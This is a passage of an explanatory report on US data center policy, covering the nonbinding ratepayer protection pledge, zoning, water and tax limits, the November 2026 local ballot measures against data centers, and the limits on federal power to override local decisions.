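- build, bring or buy enough new power supply for their data centers
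- pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers need
- pay for the power and equipment whether they use them or not
- hire and train local workers
- lend their backup generators to the grid in a shortage, when possible

The pledge doesn't bind the companies. It has no penalties and gives nobody the right to sue, and Inside Climate News called it a set of "nonbinding promises". In the third promise, the companies agree only to "voluntarily negotiate" special rates with utilities and states.

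In July, the administration added governors, utilities and developers as signers. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* counts more than 300 signers. It answers doubts about enforcement by pointing out that the people who set, charge and pay power prices have all signed. Their signatures make binding agreements more likely but don't create any. The 23 governors promised to carry out the principles only "to the greatest extent possible", and many of them can't tell their state's utility regulators how to rule. The governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, didn't sign.

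Timing is another weakness. If a company opens a data center in 2028 and pays for a power plant that opens in 2031, it may have kept its promise, but other customers would face tighter supplies for three years.

Contracts and state-approved rates are binding. The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) cites Meta's agreement with the utility Entergy in Louisiana, under which Meta pays the full cost of connecting its data center. It also cites Crusoe, a developer that powers a 900-megawatt Texas campus entirely with its own gas plant and batteries. A company that generates its own power this way avoids waiting for a grid connection, but its turbines need air permits.

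A House committee has unanimously approved the bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act. According to Missoula Current, the bill would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for their own power and infrastructure, though regulators could still reject the idea.

### Zoning, water and taxes

Local governments decide what owners can build on private land. If a city's zoning code allows data centers on a site, the developer may need only routine approval. Otherwise the developer has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit, which usually means public hearings and a vote. Officials can approve a project with conditions, such as limits on noise or a minimum distance from houses. They can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban that gives them time to write new rules.

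A lack of water can stop a project even if the site has the right zoning. A 300-megawatt data center that cools its chips by evaporating water might use more than 3 million gallons on a busy day, and a city water utility may not have that much to spare. A closed cooling system uses far less water but usually needs more electricity.

Taxes affect where companies build data centers. Many states exempt servers from sales tax. For a company buying $10 billion of equipment, an exemption from a 6% tax is worth $600 million, and the company saves again each time it replaces the servers. If a state ends its exemption, companies can still build there, but they may choose another state.

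States can also set limits. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to new users of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. FERC wouldn't let PJM do something similar, but Texas can because it regulates retail service and its main grid is largely outside FERC's authority. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

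### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Voters imposed limits directly in November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data center construction. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Capital B reported that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

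Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers. Four others, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. That much power can run about 19,000 H200s, but the limit excludes every data center large enough to qualify for faster treatment under Trump's permitting order, which requires more than 100 megawatts.

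Some of the Illinois measures were advisory questions, which let voters tell officials what they want without changing the law. A city's ban applies only within the city limits, so a developer can look for land in the next township.

Polls suggest that opposition to data centers is widespread. In a late August Economist/YouGov survey cited by Our Public Lands & Waters, 63% of Americans opposed a data center in their own community and 19% supported one. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. The 41 communities are weaker evidence of widespread opposition, because they are a tiny share of the country and opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win.

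### Whether Washington can override local decisions

Trump wrote on August 31 that the only reason a community would not want data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". He can try to persuade local officials, but he can't overrule them by executive order. Federal law overrides local law only when Congress passes a statute that does so or authorizes an agency to do it. None of the orders on energy or data center permitting includes a provision to override local zoning.

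In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. It calls for a federal law that would override many of them but not those on data center infrastructure, though it could include general permitting reforms. The Ratepayer Protection Act wouldn't override local decisions either.

Federal land is the main exception. A city generally can't use its zoning code to forbid what the federal government allows on its own property, although state environmental rules can still apply. This is why Boulder City had to appeal to the Interior Department over the Townsite project. Federal officials also have some power over the lines that supply a data center. FERC can approve certain transmission lines that a state has refused, but only in corridors the Energy Department has designated.

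Congress could go further by limiting the reasons a city council can refuse a permit. It can't order the council to issue one, because the Constitution bars it from commandeering state and local governments. Congress set similar limits for cell towers in 1996. Local governments still decide where towers go, but they have to rule within a reasonable time and explain any refusal in writing, and they can't block wireless service altogether. A similar law for data centers would leave most zoning decisions with cities like Piqua but would let a developer challenge an outright ban in court.
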